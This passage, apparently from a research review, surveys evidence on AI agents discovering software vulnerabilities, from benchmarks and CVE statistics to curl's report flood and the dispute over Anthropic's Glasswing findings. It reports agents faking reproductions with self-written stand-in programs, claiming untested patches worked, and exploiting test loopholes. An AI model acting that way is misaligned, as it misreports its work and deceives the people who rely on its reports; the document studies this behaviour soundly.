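The best result in the original 2025 study was 22%, on a sample of 300 tasks. The highest later score listed by the website Tech Jack Solutions is 83.1%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, based on one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 67% and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 scored 65%. The 2025 study's smaller sample makes the comparison inexact, but sampling can't explain a difference of about 60 points.

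Scores this high leave little room for better models to stand out. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that scores were already close to the maximum on many of the tests used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models write exploits. Two other tests, VLoc Bench and VulnGym, are mainly relevant to how a model's size affects its results.

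*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a harder version of CyberGym, comes closer to testing discovery because it gives agents only the code and the tools to build it. The agents had to find a flaw, trigger it and fix it within 90 minutes, usually on a budget of $10. The test has 920 tasks, each with one flaw on the answer list, and the median project has about 613,000 lines of code.

| Agent's model | Triggered any flaw | Fixed a flaw it had triggered | Fixed the flaw on the list |
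|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.4 found and fixed some flaw in about two thirds of the tasks, but it fixed the listed flaw in only about a fifth of them. The last column probably understates how often an agent can find the listed flaw, because an agent could stop after finding one flaw and might have found the listed one with a longer search. The other columns probably overstate how often an agent would find a flaw in current software, because old versions contain flaws that developers have since fixed. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5, an older model, search the current versions of 431 projects, it produced 56 crashes across 1,748 programs. The crashes came from 22 distinct, previously unknown flaws.

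Finding the flaw was the hard part. When given an input that triggered the flaw and the resulting crash report, GPT-5.4 produced a working fix in 87.1% of the tasks. The $10 spending limit also held back Opus 4.6, which costs more per token than the other models and fixed many more of the listed flaws without the limit.

### Starting from a CVE number

CyberGym provides the vulnerable program already set up to run. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the CVE number of a known flaw. All 30 flaws are in the firmware of connected devices, mostly routers. An agent had to look up the flaw, download the right version of the firmware, unpack it and identify the faulty program. It then had to run that program outside the device and trigger the flaw.

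Five models each made three attempts at each of 30 flaws, for 450 runs in all. Counting the best of the three attempts, they succeeded in 8 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw, or 5.3%. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, accounted for five of the eight. According to He and colleagues, it led because it was persistent, especially in finding firmware that other models had stopped looking for.

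Most agents got stuck trying to run the firmware's software. Agents averaged 13.9 points out of 15 for gathering information about the flaw, but only 3.7 out of 20 for this step. A router's software relies on the router's processor, stored settings and other hardware, and it often quits if any of them is missing. Six of the 16 successful runs involved a Xiaomi router with the same type of processor as the test machine, so the agents could run its software without imitating a different chip. An agent working on the device itself would avoid much of this difficulty, but it would be limited to the device's memory.

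In 45.3% of the runs, agents hid the failure by writing their own small program with the same kind of flaw, triggering that, and presenting the result as a reproduction. For one Xiaomi flaw, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the firmware was unavailable and built a stand-in. In the remaining run, it checked and found that it could download the firmware from Xiaomi. The reports on such stand-ins were often coherent and included valid crash signals, so a reader who saw only the report could easily have accepted it.

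The low success rate is weak evidence of whether these models can discover flaws, because an agent might spot a flaw in a router's code and still fail to run the program that contains it. But it does mean that an agent searching firmware unattended would suspect many flaws that it couldn't confirm, as Finite State's experience also suggests.

### Forescout's repeated test

In 2025, Forescout tested 50 models, including some advertised on criminal forums. Of these, 55% failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed at developing exploits. Forescout repeated the test in 2026 with only eight models, and all of them passed the basic research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* gives the impression that the 2026 test also covered 50 models.

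The basic research consisted of only two tasks. Each used a short piece of code with one flaw, taken from an existing collection, and allowed a model up to five attempts. In one task, a simple file-transfer server lacked the same length check as the program with the 16-byte name buffer. Passing shows that a model can recognise a textbook error in code that somebody has already isolated for it.

The two years' results are also hard to compare. Forescout chose the eight models because their predecessors had done well or they scored highly on other tests. It ran them as agents with tools, whereas the 2025 models had only answered in a chat. Some were also much larger. The Qwen model that failed both tasks in 2025 had 72 billion parameters, while the one that passed in 2026 has 397 billion in total and uses 17 billion for each token. The improvement is probably real, but a fall from 55% to zero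 exaggerates it. Four of the eight models completed the easier exploit task, and two completed both. OpenAI's model refused to try, so its failure isn't evidence that it lacked the ability.

Forescout then gave the same eight models a harder problem. It used an old version of OpenNDS, software that many routers use to show a login page on public Wi-Fi. Forescout's researchers had earlier found serious flaws in this software by hand. They removed some of the easier flaws and asked each model to find any that would let an attacker run commands on the device remotely. Each model had five runs.

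Only 5 of the 40 runs found such a flaw. Another 28 gave false alarms, reporting flaws that didn't exist or that an attacker couldn't exploit, and 7 found nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in three of its runs, and Gemini 3 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in one each. The other four open-weight models gave false alarms in all 20 of their runs, although they had all passed both short tasks. One of Opus's three successful runs found a flaw that Forescout's researchers had missed and that was still in the latest version.

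### How far to trust the scores

A model may have read the answers to a test during training. Forescout's short tasks came from an existing collection, and CyberGym's flaws were all public by April 2025. DARPA's organisers avoided the problem by having experts write most of the flaws by hand. But planted flaws can be unrealistic. A few in the final were backdoors that contained the word "flag", as in a hacking contest, and a system could fix them by deleting the labelled code.

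CyberGym checked for memorisation by comparing models' success rates on flaws that became public before and after their training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older flaws and 12.5% on the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. In CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, while Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. None of the differences was statistically significant, and both papers conclude that memorisation matters little. But the groups of newer flaws were small, with only 142 for GPT-4.1, so the check could easily have missed a moderate effect. It may not work at all for the latest models, because their training data probably extends past every flaw in the original CyberGym.

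Memorisation can't explain everything, though. While trying to reproduce known flaws in CyberGym, agents accidentally triggered nine that nobody had reported.

Most tests also come with much of the preparation already done for the agent. Every scored project in DARPA's final came with small test programs that feed input into its code, and the organisers didn't score five projects that lacked them. CyberGym supplies a working copy of the vulnerable program. CyberGym-E2E and ReproBench provide less of this preparation, and agents succeed much less often on them. The tests also differ in their models and flaws, so the missing preparation may explain only part of the drop. Both versions of CyberGym cover only memory errors in C and C++, so their scores don't measure how well agents find logic flaws.

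Agents can also exploit weaknesses in the test itself. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes. Shi and colleagues saw agents claim that a patch had worked without checking it, so they stopped agents from editing the test files and judge success by running the program. He and colleagues give no credit for triggering a flaw in a stand-in, but they use a language model for grading and acknowledge that its verdicts can vary.

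None of these tests includes a defender who notices the agent and responds. *ExploitGym* (2026) partly addresses this with 898 tasks that include the standard defences built into modern software. Its agents start with an input that already triggers the flaw, so it tests only exploitation. The UK AI Security Institute uses hacking puzzles and simulated multi-step attacks. The lack of defenders matters much more for attacks than for discovery, because an agent searching its own copy of a program has no defender to get past.

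## What a review of published claims and the public records show

The searches and tests so far are hard to compare because they used different models, targets and definitions of success. Lbath and colleagues, whose review supplied the autonomy scale, tried to grade all the published claims in the same way. They then compared the claims with a decade of public vulnerability records, which mostly come from people who don't sell AI models.

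### How the review graded its evidence

The review drew on 67 searches of academic databases, reports from 105 organisations, and news stories, mailing-list posts and forum discussions gathered by a search agent. Merging duplicates left 53,057 sources. Language models did most of the sifting and marked 9,859 sources as relevant, of which 6,604 dated from 2024 or later and dealt with real software. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude then read the 1,100 most important sources in full. For each value they recorded, the agents had to copy out a supporting sentence, and a script found 99.6% of these quotations word for word in the sources. This check rules out nearly all invented quotations, but an agent could still misread a genuine one.

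Each result received an autonomy level from A0 to A5 and a grade for correctness, which depends on precision:

- C0: most of the reported results are wrong, so the autonomy level doesn't count.
- C1, "capable": most of them hold up.
- C2, "expert": they hold up as often as a human expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert's rate.
- C3: expert precision on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

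This standard is demanding. Forescout's search of networking stacks found 66 new flaws but would probably get C0, because only 32% of its findings held up.

The review grades the evidence separately, from E1 to E3. E1 means that only the organisation that built the system vouches for the result. E2 means that outsiders can check some details, such as named targets or advisories, and E3 means that an independent party has confirmed the result. The review treats results on planted flaws and benchmarks as supporting evidence only.

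Two authors checked the agents' scoring in two stages. They first scored 16 parts of the map and agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of only 10 (63%). They then spelled out their scoring preferences and had the agents rescore everything. In the second stage, the two authors went through every step of the new map and agreed with the agents on the level of 107 of the 119 steps they kept (90%). They agreed with each other on 88%.

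The 90% probably overstates how well such agents would do alone, because by then they had the authors' preferences to follow, and the authors were reviewing a proposed answer. The 63% is a better guide. Agents running on Claude also graded the evidence about Claude, which makes the human check more important.

### What agents have done, and when

The date given for each advance is when evidence of it on real software was first published. These are the main steps in discovery, and those from June 2025 on also apply to validation.

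| Date | What was new | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Models did single steps in a process that people designed (A2) | Models wrote test programs for fuzzers |
| October 2024 | Agents planned and ran a whole search with some human help (A3) | Some of the finds received CVE numbers |
| May 2025 | Agents with some human help reached expert precision | Maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs that an agent called RepoAudit reported |
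| June 2025 | An agent worked without human intervention (A4) | Companies judged 72% of 886 reports from the XBOW agent to be genuine |
| August 2025 | An unaided agent reached expert precision | A system for Android apps confirmed 97% of the zero-days it reported |
| April 2026 | An open-weight model worked unaided | Chrome's developers confirmed flaws that an agent running on Kimi K2.5 had reported |
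| May 2026 | An unaided agent reached expert precision on long-examined code | Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings by Claude Mythos Preview |
| October 2026 | An open-weight model reached expert precision unaided | 94.5% of the reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro produced on one code base were true |

The June 2025 date is the least certain because XBOW's staff reviewed the agent's reports before submitting them. If XBOW is excluded, the earliest unaided work dates from August. The August claim also has a weakness because the system confirmed its own result, although it gave details that outsiders can check. The review lists several more systems that worked unaided by November 2025, so even if the summer dates are too early, agents were finding real flaws without help months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

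The Mythos figure covers only findings that the model had rated high or critical. By May, reviewers had assessed 28% of the 6,202 such findings that Anthropic had in open-source projects. Lbath and colleagues credit the confirmation to independent firms, but Anthropic took part in the assessment alongside six outside firms, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

The map also shows only the best published results. Teams whose searches produce mostly false alarms have little reason to publish, so a user who ran the same systems on a new program would probably get worse results on average. Expert precision doesn't measure how many flaws an agent missed. The October result comes from a single code base, and an open-weight model isn't necessarily small.

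### The surge in public records

The public catalogue of software flaws has grown, as we would expect if AI systems were finding flaws on a large scale. Organisations published 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, or 2.3 times as many. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The number of records increased for every type of flaw. Six issuers account for two thirds of the increase: GitHub, Oracle, Microsoft, the Linux kernel, Chrome and the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck.

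The timing is consistent with AI involvement, but only 2.4 to 2.8% of records in each quarter of 2026 credited an AI system as the finder. That came to 2,290 records in ten months, compared with 268 in all of 2025. These numbers are a minimum, because most records don't name a tool and only 43% name any finder. The records don't contain enough information to calculate a maximum.

AI's share stayed flat during 2026 while the monthly total nearly quadrupled, which is slightly puzzling. If AI had caused most of the growth, and people had credited it as often as before, its share should have risen. The most likely explanation is that much of the growth came from companies searching their own code, where there is no outside finder to credit. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, after never growing more than 1.3-fold in a year from 2019 to 2025. Records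 from third parties, such as bug bounty programmes, rose only 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. But some of the growth may have nothing to do with AI, because the count also rises when an issuer starts numbering flaws it used to fix quietly.

The age of the flaws suggests that the increase doesn't come only from programmers, or the AI systems that now write code for them, producing more flaws. From July to October 2026, flaws that were at least ten years old and rated high or critical turned up 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025, and recent code can't have caused those.

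The age figures need some care because most of the flaws in the Linux kernel could be dated, but only 2 to 3% of the others could. Most of the increase in old flaws also followed the increase in records of all kinds. However, old flaws' share of the dated records rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, which suggests a change in how people search. That would fit the use of tools that can find flaws experts and fuzzers had overlooked.

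Severity is weaker evidence. The share of records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, but with the mix of issuers held constant, it had been rising since 2023, when it was 38%. Records that credit an AI system were about as severe as others from the same issuers, so there is no sign that AI finds more severe flaws than people do.

The finders have changed too. The records list 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or organisations with no earlier credit since 2018. That share had been falling for years, to 51% in 2025. One would expect this reversal if AI were letting beginners do what used to take an expert, as with the reporter who found a WordPress flaw using free models.

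This evidence shows a change in 2026 and makes AI a very plausible cause, but it can't show how much of the increase AI caused. Measuring that would require records that name the tools people used, or a comparable body of software that nobody had searched with AI.

### What happened at curl

Maintainers see every report, including the incorrect ones that never become CVE records. The best-documented case is curl, a program and code library that billions of devices use to transfer data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about the reports as they have come in.

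In 2025 the main problem was that people sent the cURL project chatbot output describing imaginary flaws, sometimes in functions that didn't exist. The reports were long and looked serious, so someone had to check each one. Stenberg writes in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* that fewer than one in twenty reports were valid by the time he stopped paying rewards for them. The reward programme closed on February 1, 2026.

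Better tools were already useful by then. In October 2025 the curl team finished reviewing 809 possible problems that AI tools from two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, had found. About 15% of them, or roughly 120, were real and led to fixes, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. Not all of these were security flaws, but the tools found them in a program that many people had already examined.

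In the spring of 2026 the reports from outsiders improved as well. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, puts the share of confirmed reports at 15 to 16% and adds that nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that by May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg considered their quality far higher than ever before. The workload was a problem again, as it had been the year before, but this time because the team could no longer dismiss most reports quickly.

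One report in September came from an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner, the company's service for searching open-source projects. It described how curl kept using memory after freeing it, which might let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts published with it, Stenberg calls this one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, though he thinks a real attack would rarely succeed. The curl team confirmed the vulnerability within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

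In November the same service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. Anthropic's analysis had rated one of them medium and the other 44 low. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but no security problem | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these recommended a change that would have created the very flaw it warned about.

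The precision of this batch is 11% if one counts only vulnerabilities and 91% if one counts all real bugs. The model found real mistakes in the code but was poor at distinguishing which ones mattered for security. Stenberg considers the problems it reported more theoretical than those that users run into. The curl team had also recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the batch would have scored somewhat better a year earlier.

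Results at other projects differ widely. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of reports that were confirmed ranged from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections. Some of that range must come from differences in how carefully senders checked their reports and how strictly each project defines a vulnerability.

### How many reports lead to a fix

A fix is better evidence than a confirmation by the finder, because it means a maintainer thought the problem was worth fixing. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes. Three did not use language models: Google's human research team Project Zero and the fuzzing services OSS-Fuzz and syzbot.

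| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, with OpenAI | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
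| XBOW | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Programmes that send a few carefully chosen reports get most of them fixed, while those that send reports in bulk to outside maintainers get 5 to 26% fixed. Syzbot also gets a low share fixed, so the problem isn't limited to AI. A low share doesn't mean that the reports are false, either. Companies judged 72% of XBOW's closed reports genuine but had fixed only 12% of all its reports by the time of the count. OSS-Fuzz gets a much higher share fixed than syzbot, probably in part because projects sign up for it and build it into their work.

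The programmes also differ in their targets, the severity of what they find and how long maintainers have had to respond. The last difference matters a great deal for Anthropic, because about half of its reports had gone out since early September and a fix usually takes months.

### The argument over Anthropic's ledger

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's results comes from its public dashboard, which gives totals, and its ledger, which lists individual findings. Both cover only open-source software. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos, mostly fix their own products without publishing the details.

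As of November 2, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, many of them without outside review, and had released fixes for 629.

A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argued that this was a poor return. The ledger listed only 217 findings as fixed, 15 more than in September. It also contained more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, which made the author, Patrick Garrity, doubt the 94.2% figure. Garrity had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks on only two of those flaws. Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic to comment for its story, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers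 Few Fixes* (2026), but had no answer by publication.

Anthropic's own pages, written before the criticism appeared, contain answers to some of these points, most clearly the one about the number of fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and found that 217 is only the number marked as fixed in the ledger, while the dashboard counts 629. The dashboard's count in September was 421, as quoted by Garrity in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). By that measure, maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in two months, not 15. Anthropic doesn't explain why its two counts differ. Part of the reason may be that the ledger reveals a finding's details only when the period for private disclosure ends.

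VulnCheck also seems to have misread the duplicates. Garrity took them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic withheld them, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates are embarrassing for a different reason, which is that maintainers had already received many of them. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports directly to maintainers, but its November total was about 3,200, after it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

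The criticism of the 94.2% figure is stronger. The figure covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed, and it may not hold for the rest because Anthropic prioritized those rated high or critical. It also counts real bugs that had already been reported or that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact. A finding can therefore count as a true positive on the dashboard even if the maintainers don't consider it a vulnerability, and curl's 36 harmless bugs show how often that can happen.

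Maintainers also gave lower severity ratings than Claude did. Among the findings both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Ratings from the experts Anthropic hired had matched Claude's far more often, which suggests that the experts' ratings are a poor substitute for maintainers' ratings.

The small number of attacks is weak evidence of whether the flaws were dangerous, because Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them first. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, and Cornelißen himself runs a smaller AI search service. Neither has an obvious interest in making Anthropic look good. Based on the figures that all sides accept, Anthropic's models have found at least several hundred flaws that maintainers thought worth fixing. The figure of 37,966 is best read as a count of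 suspected flaws.

### Times to fix and to attack

It is not clear that maintainers have fallen behind or that attackers have moved faster, even though the number of flaws on record has more than doubled.

To study fixes, Lbath and colleagues used a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but that quarter has only 28 cases. The deadline may keep the median steady, because vendors plan around it. The sample excludes reports that credit an AI system. The median also leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed, where an overload would show up first.

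Chrome's developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For outside reports that credit an AI system, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may come with better evidence, or they may concern flaws that are easier to fix.

The data on attacks come from the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Among flaws that reached the list within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24 and 30% were listed on or before the day of the record, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared a little later in 2026, after a median of 5 days, up from 1 or 2.

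The security company Mandiant reports that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. In 2025, the first known attack came, on average, about 7 days before the patch. But most of that fall happened before language models were finding flaws in real software.

Attackers could probably move faster than they do. In demonstrations, Mythos Preview turned published browser patches into working exploits within hours. Independent discovery of the same flaw is also becoming a practical problem. Three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks in the autumn of 2026, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed disclosure date. By an older estimate, outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of secret zero-days in a year. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

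Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady figures. Defenders may have handled more flaws, and more severe ones, without slowing down. Or attackers may not yet be using these systems on a large scale, or may be using them in ways the catalogues don't capture. The records are consistent with both explanations, because a median delay would stay the same if the number of attacks doubled while their timing didn't change, and CISA lists a flaw only once it has reliable evidence of an attack. The comparison also ends with records from mid-July 2026, and the number of new records kept climbing after that.

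## Attempts to repeat the results with small and open-weight models

A small device could run only a small open-weight model, so the most useful evidence comes from attempts to repeat the frontier models' discoveries with weaker ones. Many people tried this in April 2026, during an argument over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited access to the model to give defenders a head start. Critics answered that much of the ability was already available, because finding flaws depends less on the model than on the harness around it.

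Nearly everyone in the argument had a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells models, and most of the companies that stressed the importance of the harness sell harnesses.

### One function at a time

AISLE, one of the two companies whose tools had found bugs in curl in 2025, sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, published a test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* within two days of Anthropic's announcement. AISLE extracted the functions containing two flaws that Anthropic had announced, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. It gave each function to eight cheap or open-weight models, which had no tools and answered a single question.

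The FreeBSD flaw is a larger version of the mistake with the 16-byte name buffer. The function sets aside 128 bytes, fills 32 of them and copies in data from the network without checking that it fits in the remaining 96. All eight models noticed this. Only one model completely explained the OpenBSD flaw, which is harder because a model has to notice both the missing check and the faulty comparison and see how they combine.

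| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Found the FreeBSD flaw | AISLE's grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Correct runs on the repaired FreeBSD function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3.6 billion | 20 billion | yes | C | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.1 billion | 120 billion | yes | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | yes | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | yes | F | 2 of 3 |
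| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 671 billion | yes | B- | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | not given | not given | yes | A- | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | not given | not given | yes | D | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not given | not given | yes | C+ | not tested |

AISLE added the test in the last column after a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function even after the developers had repaired it. Of 19 runs on the repaired function, 13 ended in a false alarm, usually based on the claim that a negative length could pass the new check. That is impossible because the code stores the length as a type of number that has no negative values.

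These false alarms make the perfect score on the flawed function much less impressive, because a model that called every function flawed would also have earned it. If a program had 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model flagged all ten along with two thirds of the safe ones, only ten of its about 6,670 reports would be real. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a freshly repaired function still looks a lot like a flawed one, but the test didn't measure how much lower.

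AISLE also helped the models through its prompts. It told them that the length in the FreeBSD function came from a network packet. For OpenBSD, it advised them to consider how the comparison behaves when numbers wrap around from their maximum to zero, which is about half of the answer.

Fort calls ability in this field "jagged", meaning it doesn't rise smoothly with model size. GPT-OSS-120b did best on OpenBSD but misread a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. The smaller GPT-OSS-20b read it correctly, while most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models that AISLE tried got it wrong. This comparison is weak evidence because it uses one short program, and many of the models tried it only once.

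### A whole kernel with a cheap model

One objection is that pointing a model at the right function removes most of the work. The FreeBSD function is about 60 lines long, in a kernel of 7.5 million lines. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a full search, but argues that a good harness narrows the search to small pieces of code anyway.

Fort reports a second test in *System Over Model*, intended to avoid hand-picking the function. AISLE wrote a simple scanner called nano-analyzer, which processes each file separately. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it, then uses the briefing to look for flaws. Finally, it reviews each suspected flaw several times, searching the rest of the code for anything that would make the flaw harmless. The scanner never runs the program being examined.

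AISLE first ran the scanner on the complete 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw in two of three runs. It didn't report that flaw in any of three runs on the repaired file, whereas in the earlier test it had raised a false alarm every time. The model was the same, so the improvement must have come from the harness. Fort doesn't count any other false alarms the model may have raised in the file.

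To scan the whole kernel, AISLE used GPT-5.4 nano, which was OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The scanner checked about 35,000 files in ten hours and flagged hundreds of suspected flaws. AISLE took the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and examined them more closely with coding assistants.

Some of the findings were real. Rick Macklem, who maintains FreeBSD's network file system, confirmed one bug in the same part of the kernel as Anthropic's flaw. AISLE also reproduced a memory error in networking code that was about 26 years old. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating that error when Fort wrote. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 findings turned out to be false, and AISLE didn't give the hundreds below them the same review, so the share of all the sweep's findings that were real is unknown.

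All of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel and the tests of six models, cost under $100 in model charges. That comes to less than a third of a cent for each FreeBSD file. The figure leaves out people's time, and Fort doesn't list the coding assistants among the things it covers.

The sweep is weaker evidence about small devices than it first appears. GPT-5.4 nano is a closed model of undisclosed size, so nobody outside OpenAI could install it on a router or a laptop. AISLE tried the small open-weight models only on files it already knew contained a flaw. GPT-OSS-20b found the 26-year-old error in all three runs. This is probably the best result for a truly small model in AISLE's tests, and the model can't have memorised the answer, since nobody had published the flaw. But AISLE knew about the error only because a cheap model had found it, which makes it an unusually easy target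 for other cheap models.

Three runs per model are also very few, since a model that finds a flaw half the time will succeed in all three runs in one test out of eight. AISLE had better information about what the scanner misses. Its full system had found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a common encryption library, but the scanner reliably detected only a handful of these, and some were missed by every model.

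At the end of April, FreeBSD published three advisories that credit AISLE. Fort counts the same number for Anthropic in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*. An AISLE researcher found the flaws credited to AISLE with the company's full system, but Fort doesn't say which models the system used. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later claimed that the system matches Mythos at finding vulnerabilities with widely available models, even on computers cut off from outside networks. Such computers can still be large servers, so the claim doesn't help in judging small models. In October, AISLE announced that it was joining Cohere, a company that develops language models.

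### The right file, but not the right function

Three other groups gave models the whole file and left them to find the flaw. This is easier than searching a kernel but harder than examining one function.

For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models a plain request to find the vulnerability and ran each model eight times. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, none of which is small.

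In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security, which also sells a security product, tested only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The model first divided each file into parts, 42 in the FreeBSD case. A separate agent then examined each part and could open other files to check a suspicion.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026), from University College London, tested three models on six flaws that public evidence connects with Mythos. Agents had the right file, tools for searching the code and up to 15 minutes, but nothing that described the flaw. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. This study had the strictest scoring, because a person compared every answer with the published fix.

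The next table shows how often the announced flaw was a model's main finding, beside AISLE's two tests.

| Test | What the model had to work with | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | one function and a hint | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Fort, second test | whole file, a briefing and repeated reviews | 13 of 18 runs | not reported |
| Vidoc Security | whole file, divided among agents | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
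| David and Gervais | whole file and search tools | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |
| Semgrep | whole file and a plain request | 2 of 40 runs | 1 of 40 runs |

The results for Opus 4.6 are the strongest evidence that the harness matters. The model missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's runs on the whole file but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs, which divided the file. The groups graded answers differently, but that can hardly explain such a large gap, so dividing the file probably made most of the difference. The choice of model clearly mattered too, since GPT-5.4 missed the same flaw in all three of its runs in Vidoc's harness.

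Semgrep concludes that no model found either flaw without extremely revealing hints, but the models did better than that in its own tests. When given only the FreeBSD function, both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the flaw and how it worked in all eight runs. They missed the top score because it also required the exact size of the overflow or the limit that allowed it. Semgrep recommends having an ordinary scanner pick out suspicious code before a model reads it, and admits that this conclusion suits it.

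A different weakness of Vidoc's results is that the company doesn't report how many false alarms came from the other 41 parts of the FreeBSD file. Its method is also expensive. Scanning a file cost up to $30, and scanning the kernel's 35,000 files at that price would cost about $1 million. Both models also found a flaw in how the encryption library Botan decides which certificates to trust, but they only came close to finding the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

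In the London study, GPT-5.5 found the assigned flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, and the open-weight Kimi K2 never found it. The study lists a score of 1 in 18 for Claude Opus 4.7, but the model identifier it gives belongs to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, so the result shouldn't count against newer Claude models. Kimi K2 submitted 21 suspected flaws, more than either of the other models. Most failures occurred because a model settled on something plausible in the right file and stopped looking. Some of the suspected flaws that were marked wrong may be real, because the study checked only whether they matched the published fix.

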